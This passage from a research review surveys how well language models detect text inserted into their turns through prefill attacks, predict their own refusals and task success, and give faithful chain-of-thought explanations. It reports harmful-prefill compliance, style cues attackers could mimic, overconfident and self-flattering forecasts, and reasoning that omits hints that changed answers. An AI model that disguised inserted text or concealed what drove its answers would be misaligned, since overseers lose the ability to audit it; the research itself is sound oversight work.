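The other experiment used harmless prefills that had nothing to do with the user's request. The Qwen models' gaps nearly vanished, which suggests that these models had been reacting to harm. The Gemma models tested had gaps at least as large as with harmful prefills, so they must have been using some other clue, perhaps that the reply did not fit the question.

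Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine of the models to claim their normal replies and reject prefilled ones. This widened the gap in every model with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their normal replies. But the improvement did not extend to the question about tampering, where Llama-3.1-8B's gap fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, depending on the training method.

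The training also made most models more likely to comply with a harmful prefill. The attack's success rate rose most in Gemma-3-27B, by 28.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest this happens because the same weights produce both the harmful continuation and the later answer about it, so training one can change the other. A developer who measured only the trained skill would have seen it improve but missed that the model had become easier to attack.

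### Frontier models and inserted text

When an attack uses harmful text, it is hard to tell whether a model recognizes the attack or just the harm. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's preference, as reasoning, as the start of an answer or as a complete earlier turn.

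When asked whether someone had inserted any of its previous text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text was. It never flagged its own text as inserted. At the 35% detection rate, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text) was about 68%, compared with 50% for chance.

The basic test required an immediate answer. Under the strongest questioning, Opus 4.5 detected about 95% of inserted reasoning. For complete earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when the model could reason first or received a detailed description of the attack. Asking the model whether it had written every word, without mentioning an attack, led to fewer detections than the basic test. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a poor question rather than a lack of ability.

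With inserted earlier turns, Opus 4.5 also returned to its original preference without reporting anything wrong in 28% of cases. With inserted openings, in 28% of cases it went along with the insertion but identified it when asked. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that resists an attack will report it, or that a model that reports an attack resisted it.

### Style, formatting and the missing memory of authorship

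To find out what the models were detecting, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detecting the text by 4.7. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied those odds by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of the model going back to its own preference by 32. Opus 4.5 was less likely to detect text that imitated its style using examples of its own replies. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, responded to whether the text argued for or against its preference, but not to the change of style.

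The researchers also sorted the reasons that Opus 4.5 gave for 2,322 detections. The table shows how often it cited the most common ones.

| Reason given | Inserted reasoning | Inserted opening | Inserted earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure or format | 97.0% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Style unlike its own | 25.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Claims of experiences or tastes it lacks | 7.7% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
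| Contradiction between parts of the reply | 15.9% | 11.5% | 50.2% |

For inserted reasoning, the unusual feature was nearly always a visible marker that opens a block of reasoning, which Opus 4.5 rarely writes when answering casual questions. The high detection rate for inserted reasoning may therefore depend on a marker that a more careful attacker could leave out. These reasons are the model's own explanations, so they may not be the true causes, but the rephrasing experiment independently supports the role of style.

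Formatting also mattered in longer transcripts. A software tool had added hidden tags to messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags. GPT-5.2 and Gemini seemed to use success as a clue, since they were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

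In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues showed 14 models the same conversations, some with a reply replaced by foreign text. Opus 4.6 was the best at telling the altered conversations from the unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

A model has no separate record of who wrote each word in its turn. When it answers a follow-up question, it processes the transcript, and identical text produces the same internal signals whoever wrote it. It can only infer authorship. If x is the text, an ideal judge would calculate

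odds(inserted, given x) = odds(inserted) × q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model would have written x in that context, and q(x) is the probability that an outsider would have inserted it. If an outsider imitates the model perfectly, the two probabilities are equal and the text provides no evidence. Failing to detect such an insertion is not a failure of self-knowledge.

Estimating p(x) requires self-knowledge, because the model has to judge what it would have written, including whether it would have refused. Style and harm are legitimate clues to this, and Opus 4.5's use of style shows that it has some accurate knowledge of its own habits. But when Opus 4.6 denies writing its own successful work, it is wrong about its habits. The Qwen models' results suggest that they follow a cruder rule, that harmful text is not theirs, which fails when the inserted text is harmless.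 Hidden tags are evidence about the software that handled the message, not about the model.

The same distinction applies to confidence. When a model accepts a false comment on a web page, its main failure is trusting a bad source, and its confidence is wrong because it relies on that comment. The altered images come closer to isolating a failure of self-knowledge because they reverse the confidence ranking without changing the answers. However, the main evidence for this comes from internal measures.

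An overseer who wants to know whether a model wrote a reply often has a better source than the model, because the software that assembles the conversation can record which words the model generated and which came from elsewhere. Without such a record, a model's claim that it meant a reply is weak evidence that nobody interfered. Asking a model to confess after a jailbreak relies on the same uncertain inference.

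## Can models predict what they will do in hard or borderline cases?

A model needs some idea of what it would normally write to judge whether it wrote a passage. Self-prediction tests this knowledge before the model does a task. An overseer might ask a model whether it would refuse a certain request, or how likely it is to fix a bug, and act on the prediction without running the task.

### How to test a forecast

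The experimenter shows the model a prompt and asks what it would do, then gives it the same prompt in a new conversation and compares the prediction with what the model does. The conversation has to be new because a model that can see its prediction may act to match it.

A model asked what exact output it would give can ignore the word "would" and just respond to the prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked models about a property of the output, such as its second character. A model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict "u". The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

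Forecasts also need to be compared with a baseline. If small edits to a prompt change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always forecasting "no change". In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) therefore subtract from the model's score the score of a dummy predictor that knows how often each outcome occurs but never sees the prompt. By this measure, current models have some skill at predicting themselves, but they can still be far off. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one problem would call at least one of a list of common functions, but the code did so in only one of five attempts.

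### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model can beat the baseline without privileged access, because many models behave alike. The usual control is cross-prediction. Experimenters train two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then test how well each predicts what the first model does on new prompts. If the first model predicts better, it may have information about itself that the records lack.

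Binder and colleagues trained models to predict behaviour, using about 30,000 examples per model. On datasets that neither model had trained on, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

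In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of forecasts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that it was not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

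The researchers propose that a model predicts a property of its response by simulating the response internally and then reading off the property. That would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, where they could not beat the baseline at predicting the length of a response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review would be positive. A model can work out its next word in one pass through the network, but not a whole review.

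The advantage also disappeared on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user. This behavior matters much more to an overseer than the second character of an answer. Llama predicted whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behavior, reached 76.5%, so Llama showed no special insight into its own sycophancy.

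The training did not carry over to more distant tasks either. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, the trained models improved at predicting tokens, a task that resembled their training, but did not improve consistently on the other tasks. They also did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Is the advantage only similarity?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. A model's answers may predict other models better the more those models resemble it. Every model resembles itself most, so it would then predict itself best even with no access to its own workings. Comparing Llama with GPT-4o can't rule this out, because the two models are very different.

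To test the idea, they used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, came from asking the model questions such as which sentence is better English. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches the ΔDirect of a near-identical model B. Song and colleagues found no closer match once they controlled for how similar the models were. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25.

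This makes similarity a serious rival explanation but does not directly refute Binder's result. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and asked about good English rather than what the model would write. A model that knows its own habits could still answer such a question from its knowledge of grammar. The decisive experiment would repeat Binder's training with a second model nearly identical to the first.

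Later results are mixed. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to forecast how often an edit would change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but Qwen and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outside observers predict it more than explanations written by models from other families did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models predict themselves better because they have privileged access to their own learned concepts, but that these results do not show that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

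*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests self-prediction without asking for a forecast. A model sees a multiple-choice question again and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to work out what it would have said. Several frontier models of the time changed their answers more often in this game than in a control where they were told that their earlier response had been lost. But the answer probabilities of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also became more spread out during the game, so these two may have just answered more randomly.

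If a model has no special access to facts about itself, an overseer may learn as much about what it will do from the measured behaviour of a closely related model as from the model's own forecast.

### Forecasting refusals

Refusals are a natural test of self-prediction because developers train models to refuse some requests and not others. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive subjects, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, with three phrasings of each. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then received the request in a fresh conversation.

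Gondil separates how well a model tells its future refusals from its future answers, called sensitivity, from any general tendency to forecast refusal. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model forecast. The false alarm rate is the share of the requests it actually answered for which it had forecast a refusal. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2. If the two rates are equal, its forecasts carry no information and d′ is zero.

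All four models had high overall sensitivity, from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often their forecasts were right, with requests grouped by how often the model refused them.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
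| Refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused 80–100% of the time | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Llama's sensitivity was 3.29, but it predicted refusal far too often, so it was wrong about nearly a third of the requests it almost always answered. A developer could partly correct this by raising the threshold for counting a prediction as a refusal.

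The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because GPT-5.2 understood "refuse" differently from the stricter definition.

Human judgement of which requests were borderline poorly predicted where the forecasts would fail. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong for 9.0% of the requests that Gondil had labelled borderline, compared with 20.7% of those labelled likely harmful. The borderline requests were refused only 0.3% of the time, so a forecast of "I will answer" was nearly always right, whereas the likely harmful ones were refused 57% of the time.

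### Could anyone have predicted the inconsistent cases?

Forecasts were right only 56% to 79% of the time on requests that the model sometimes refused. But if a model refuses a request more or less at random, with probability p, no yes-or-no forecast can be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. With three phrasings, a refusal rate in one of the middle groups generally means that the model refused one or two of them, so the same forecast for all three could be right at most 67% of the time.

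By that standard, GPT-5.2 did about as well as a model could without telling the phrasings apart, and Llama did worse. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, which suggests they had some idea of which phrasings they would refuse. However, each had only 32 to 38 such requests, so the margin is uncertain.

Gondil also reports that d′ falls by 40% to 75% on inconsistent requests. That comparison is doubtful, because the hit rate is undefined when a model never refused any phrasing of a request, and d′ then depends on the value one substitutes. With only three phrasings per request, the closest possible refusal rates to 50% are 33% and 67%. This explains why Gondil found almost no requests with a rate near 50%, which Gondil interprets as a sign that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and complying.

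A model that refuses a request two times in three can't reliably predict whether it will refuse next time, but it can report low confidence in its forecast. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't, giving top confidence to 87% of its forecasts. It treated a quarter of the requests inconsistently, so it must have given top confidence to at least 48% of its forecasts about those requests. Of all its errors, 80% came at top confidence. Its error rate was about 10% at top confidence and 17% below it, so its confidence was little help in deciding which forecasts to check. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding rates were 1.7% and about 20%.

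To settle the objection, an experimenter would have to run each phrasing many times, estimate how often the model refuses it, and calculate the best score any forecaster could achieve. The experimenter should then compare the model's forecasts with that maximum and with another model's forecasts for the same requests. If both models score well below the maximum, the behaviour is predictable but neither model can predict it well. If the other model does better, the first lacks knowledge about itself that the other model has. Gondil made neither comparison.

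Blandfort and Pawar made both for other kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. They tested 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, and calculated a noise ceiling c for each, which is the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach given the random variation in the measurements. They also estimated how much of the predictable variation was specific to each model:

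specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the predictable variation is specific to the model. This share was about 4% for exam performance, where models do poorly on the same subjects, but as high as 97% for following policies as an agent. There was therefore a lot of model-specific behaviour that a model with real self-knowledge could have predicted.

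Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their forecasts correlated only weakly with their own behaviour, at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' forecasts about themselves predicted the target model better still, at 0.35. The median forecast reached only 27% of its noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the randomness in the data, so randomness was not the main reason the forecasts were weak.

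Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general mainly made their forecasts more flattering. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when shown the questions. Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, forecast their own behaviour no better than smaller models did, though the data could not rule out a small advantage.

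Blandfort and Pawar suggest why Binder's training worked on single prompts but broad forecasts fail. The network computes its response to a single prompt in one pass, so training can connect that response to a report of it. But no single pass represents how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so its forecasts partly described how it behaved before the training.

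### Will the agent finish the job?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what its confidence should track at step t:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything that has happened so far, and Y is 1 if the agent eventually succeeds. The target is the final result because several next steps may be reasonable. Pooling forecasts across steps and tasks can make an agent seem more perceptive than it is, since some tasks are obviously easier and long runs differ from short ones.

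In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first had models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked the tasks better, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers turned off reasoning in these tests because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast.

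They then offered models nine contracts in sequence, each earning a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The models could solve half of them and saw the result of each one they accepted. After nine contracts, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and made a profit, mainly because it became more cautious, not because it got better at picking the right ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models' overconfident forecasts cost them money, since their choices were reasonable given those forecasts.

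The final experiment used 499 real software repairs. After each tool call, ten models estimated their chance of succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they solved and slowly on those they failed, until it was similar for both. Most OpenAI models got better at telling the two apart. Reasoning models were no better than the others.

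*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder repairs, which typically required changes to about four files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. The table gives its average estimates for 100 tasks.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished repair |
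|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Here confidence fell during the work, whereas Barkan's Sonnet models grew more confident. The tasks and models differed, and the prompt may also have contributed, since it told the second copy to look for signs of confusion. The drop in confidence was not a very useful sign of failure. It was about as large on successful repairs as on failed ones, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it was slightly larger on the successful ones. Three quarters of the way through, the AUROC was close to chance for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.53) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.52), and higher for Gemini 3 Pro (0.64).

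Claude Opus 4.5's estimate went from too cautious at 17% to far too confident at 61% once it saw a finished repair. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one example, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, correctly identifying that it would need an exact setting name it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before starting than afterward, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

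Asking the model to find bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally on good and bad repairs, so a simple numerical correction would have worked as well. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad repairs, but the differences were too small to be sure of.

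*Last Step Matters* (2026) found similar overconfidence on long tasks. Halfway through their work, agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65% and their calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. The gap between confidence and success may shrink as agents become more capable, even if their self-knowledge does not improve, because a forecast of 77% is accurate for an agent that succeeds 77% of the time. A better test of progress is therefore whether agents are more confident on tasks they complete than on tasks they fail. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that probes gave a better signal of eventual success than the agents' output did.

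### Tasks that combine skills

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of statistics questions and 70% of tax law questions. If the two kinds of error are independent, it should correctly answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions that need both. A model could know its accuracy in each subject and still badly overestimate its accuracy on the combined questions by predicting 70%.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 112 tasks that covered every pairing of eight subjects. The models were mostly open ones, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the only leading commercial model. Before each task, the model forecast its chance of getting it right. Wang then calculated a compositional calibration error over the set of tasks T:

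CCE = (1 / |T|) Σₜ ( |p_ab(t) − acc_ab(t)| − |p_a(t) − acc_a(t)| )

In this formula, p_ab and acc_ab are the model's forecast and accuracy on the combined task, and p_a and acc_a are its forecast and accuracy on the task's main subject alone. The measure is meant to show how much worse the forecasts get when skills are combined. If a model forecasts 80% accuracy on combined tasks and gets 40% right, but forecasts 75% on the main subject alone and gets 70% right, the measure equals 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

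The actual errors ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, but they may overstate the problem. A model that tries a task once scores either 1 or 0, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% would always be off by 0.5. Subtracting the single-subject error removes this effect only if Wang scored both parts the same way.

Every model's average forecast on the combined tasks was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right, so they were all overconfident by at least 19 percentage points. These averages don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from combining skills, because the models were also overconfident in single subjects. Wang also gave models their own scores by subject before a set of practical tasks. In their weak subjects, the models went ahead and answered wrongly about 60% of the time, the same as without the scores.

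### From hard tasks to unusual inputs

The refusal, coding and combined-skill experiments used difficult or borderline tasks, but the inputs were well formed and not designed to mislead the model. For example, Gondil did not add jailbreaks, so the results do not show whether a model can predict when a jailbreak will work on it. Researchers have tested models' predictions about unusual inputs much less.

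Some experiments tested whether models trained to forecast their own behaviour could do so on inputs unlike their training data. Binder's models could forecast a familiar property, such as the second character of their response, on new datasets, but training did not help them with new kinds of question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had more success when training on more varied examples. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on thousands of such results got better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, even with prompts from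 a different source.

Song and colleagues gave models grammatical nonsense and strings of random words, and asked which of two words was the better continuation. Different models should agree less on such text than on Wikipedia articles, which leaves more room for a model to show knowledge specifically about itself. None of the models showed such knowledge.

MIRROR tested 14 models on 320 adversarial trials each, pairing every trial with an ordinary version for comparison. On average, the models' confidence signals moved by less than 7 points out of 100 between the two versions. This measures only how stable the signals were, so a model whose confidence stayed the same would have scored perfectly even if its answers got much worse.

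Zeng and colleagues give the clearest example of a model failing to predict its response to a misleading input, though it is a single case. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers added a short false statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked, both models predicted that the edited prompt would not change their answer.

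## Are a model's explanations less faithful on hard or unfamiliar problems?

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output. A model that fails to predict that a false statement will change its answer can also fail to mention the statement when it explains the answer afterwards. An unfaithful explanation can still sound expert, as when models justified diagnoses with details of images that nobody had attached.

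Most studies examine chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that a model's internal reasoning is hard to interpret, so researchers usually infer unfaithfulness from inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Such inconsistencies appear on standard benchmarks even when nobody has tried to mislead the model.

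### The hint test

The standard test creates a cause that the experimenter knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model switched to C, Young assumed that the hint was responsible, and another model judged whether the written reasoning relied on it:

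faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted option that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Chen, Benton and colleagues had made this test well known in 2025 with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models acknowledged hints less often on the harder science questions from GPQA than on exam questions from MMLU.

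A comparison like this has to allow for answers that change by chance, because answers to hard questions are less stable. Suppose a hint really changes 20 answers and the model acknowledges it every time. If another nine answers change for unrelated reasons, about three of them will land on the hinted option, since there are three options to switch to. The measured acknowledgment rate is then 20/23, or 87%, although the model was perfectly faithful. An experimenter can estimate this error from how often answers switch to options the hint did not name.

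Young tested 12 openly released reasoning models, the newest from around the start of 2026. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Chen's study, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. These figures therefore can't show that models have become more faithful since Chen's study. A different scoring method raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

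The overall rates combine MMLU and GPQA, but the differences between models give some indication of the effect of difficulty. The six models that were most accurate without hints had an average faithfulness rate of 78%, compared with 60% for the other six. The questions were harder for the less accurate models, so their lower faithfulness fits Chen's result. However, the models also differ in training, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, one of the less accurate models, scored 81.0%.

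The kind of hint had a clearer effect. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning, but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation must omit something. Many explanations that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests, including more than half in some models. When models could generate more reasoning, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

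An omission can still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the professor's supposed opinion decided the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint can bias each of the many small choices a model makes as it reasons, such as which fact to bring up next, towards one answer. The resulting argument may be plausible at every step, and the model may really have used it, but it leaves out why the model argued for that answer.

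### Reasoning on problems unlike the training data

Hints are a familiar kind of text, added to a familiar kind of question. To study unfamiliar problems, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned to transform short strings of letters with two operations, writing out each step. One replaced every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end.

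The models were always right on combinations of operations they had trained on, but on new combinations of the same operations, they got all the steps and the answer right only 0.01% of the time. In one test, they had trained on every pair of operations except moving the first letter twice. On that pair, their written steps were right 100% of the time, but their final answers were right only 0.01% of the time.

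Models also gave right answers with wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order. For example, ABCD becomes NOPQ and then OPQN, or BCDA and then OPQN. When models trained on only one order were asked to use the other, they always got the right answer, but their steps were always wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful. But the models may have applied the operations in the order they were trained on, in which case the steps accurately record what they did, and their mistake was not following the requested order.

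Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until their reasoning had the usual length. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt lowered performance, especially when the change affected the letters or the names of the operations.

The paper supports its account with a theorem:

expected test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as training data grow

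Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem allows the error to grow with Δ but doesn't imply that it will, since a model that reasoned perfectly everywhere would also satisfy the theorem.

It is hard to generalise from these models to commercial ones, because they were trained only on a few letter puzzles, whereas commercial models are trained on an enormous variety of problems. The models also learned the unseen kind of puzzle quickly when it made up just 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, but only after fine-tuning them on the same puzzles. They acknowledge that natural language is richer than their puzzles.

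*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural task, machine-generated school maths problems for which a program can check every step. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. On problems like these, right answers nearly always came with valid solutions. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid solutions. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and format but calculated a quantity from the wrong inputs, an error that is hard for a reader to spot.

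Luck explains some of these right answers. If nearly all the wrong answers also had invalid solutions, then about 30% of the invalid solutions led to a right answer. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. The checker also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the right value. Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured whether the solutions were valid, not whether they were faithful. A model could make an error in its solution and still rely on that solution to reach its answer.

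### When a model needs its written reasoning

There is a good argument that faithfulness should improve on hard problems. A model can work out 7 + 5 internally, then write a justification that need not reflect how it got the answer. If a problem has too many steps for that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text becomes part of the computation. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, treats chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

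*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without planted errors was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively.

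Jia and Mu had planted only numerical errors in the school maths problems and only verbal errors in the other sets, so they also ran the missing combinations. Verbal errors on school maths carried through 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors on harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. Some of the wrong answers on hard problems might have occurred without the planted error, but the continuations that went wrong repeated more of the planted words than those that ignored the error.

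The pattern was weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with reasoning training, which carried fewer errors through to the answer. Current frontier models also have reasoning training, so the pattern may be weaker in them too. The experiment shows that the text affects the answer, but not that the original text described everything that happened inside the model.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to read the internal activations of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could identify a model's final answer long before its written reasoning revealed it. On hard GPQA questions, the models seemed to be working towards an answer as they wrote. Stopping the reasoning once a probe indicated that the model was confident in its answer shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA, with similar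 accuracy.

Puduppully's results suggest the same thing. Models trained on solutions copied from unrelated problems wrote irrelevant working but still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. They solved only 20% of problems with 15 operations, and on longer ones they did about as well as if they had always answered zero. But a model can need its written working even if people can't use it. Lightly scrambling the training solutions barely changed accuracy, even on the longest problems, although none of the solutions those models wrote passed the checks.

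Chen found less faithfulness on GPQA than on MMLU, while Boppana found more genuine reasoning on GPQA. The hints in Chen's prompts may explain the difference, because a hint can make a hard question easy. A model that has read "the answer is C" doesn't need to work anything out, and that need is what usually makes its text faithful. If so, an overseer could rely more on written reasoning when a hard problem offers no shortcut than when the prompt contains an answer to copy.

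Most of this evidence concerns problems that are hard but familiar in kind. Zhao's and Puduppully's results suggest a separate risk on unfamiliar problems, where the model may write steps that follow a style it learned in training but do not support its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that even faithful reasoning may not help if the problem is too difficult for the person or program checking it.

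### Training models to explain their decisions

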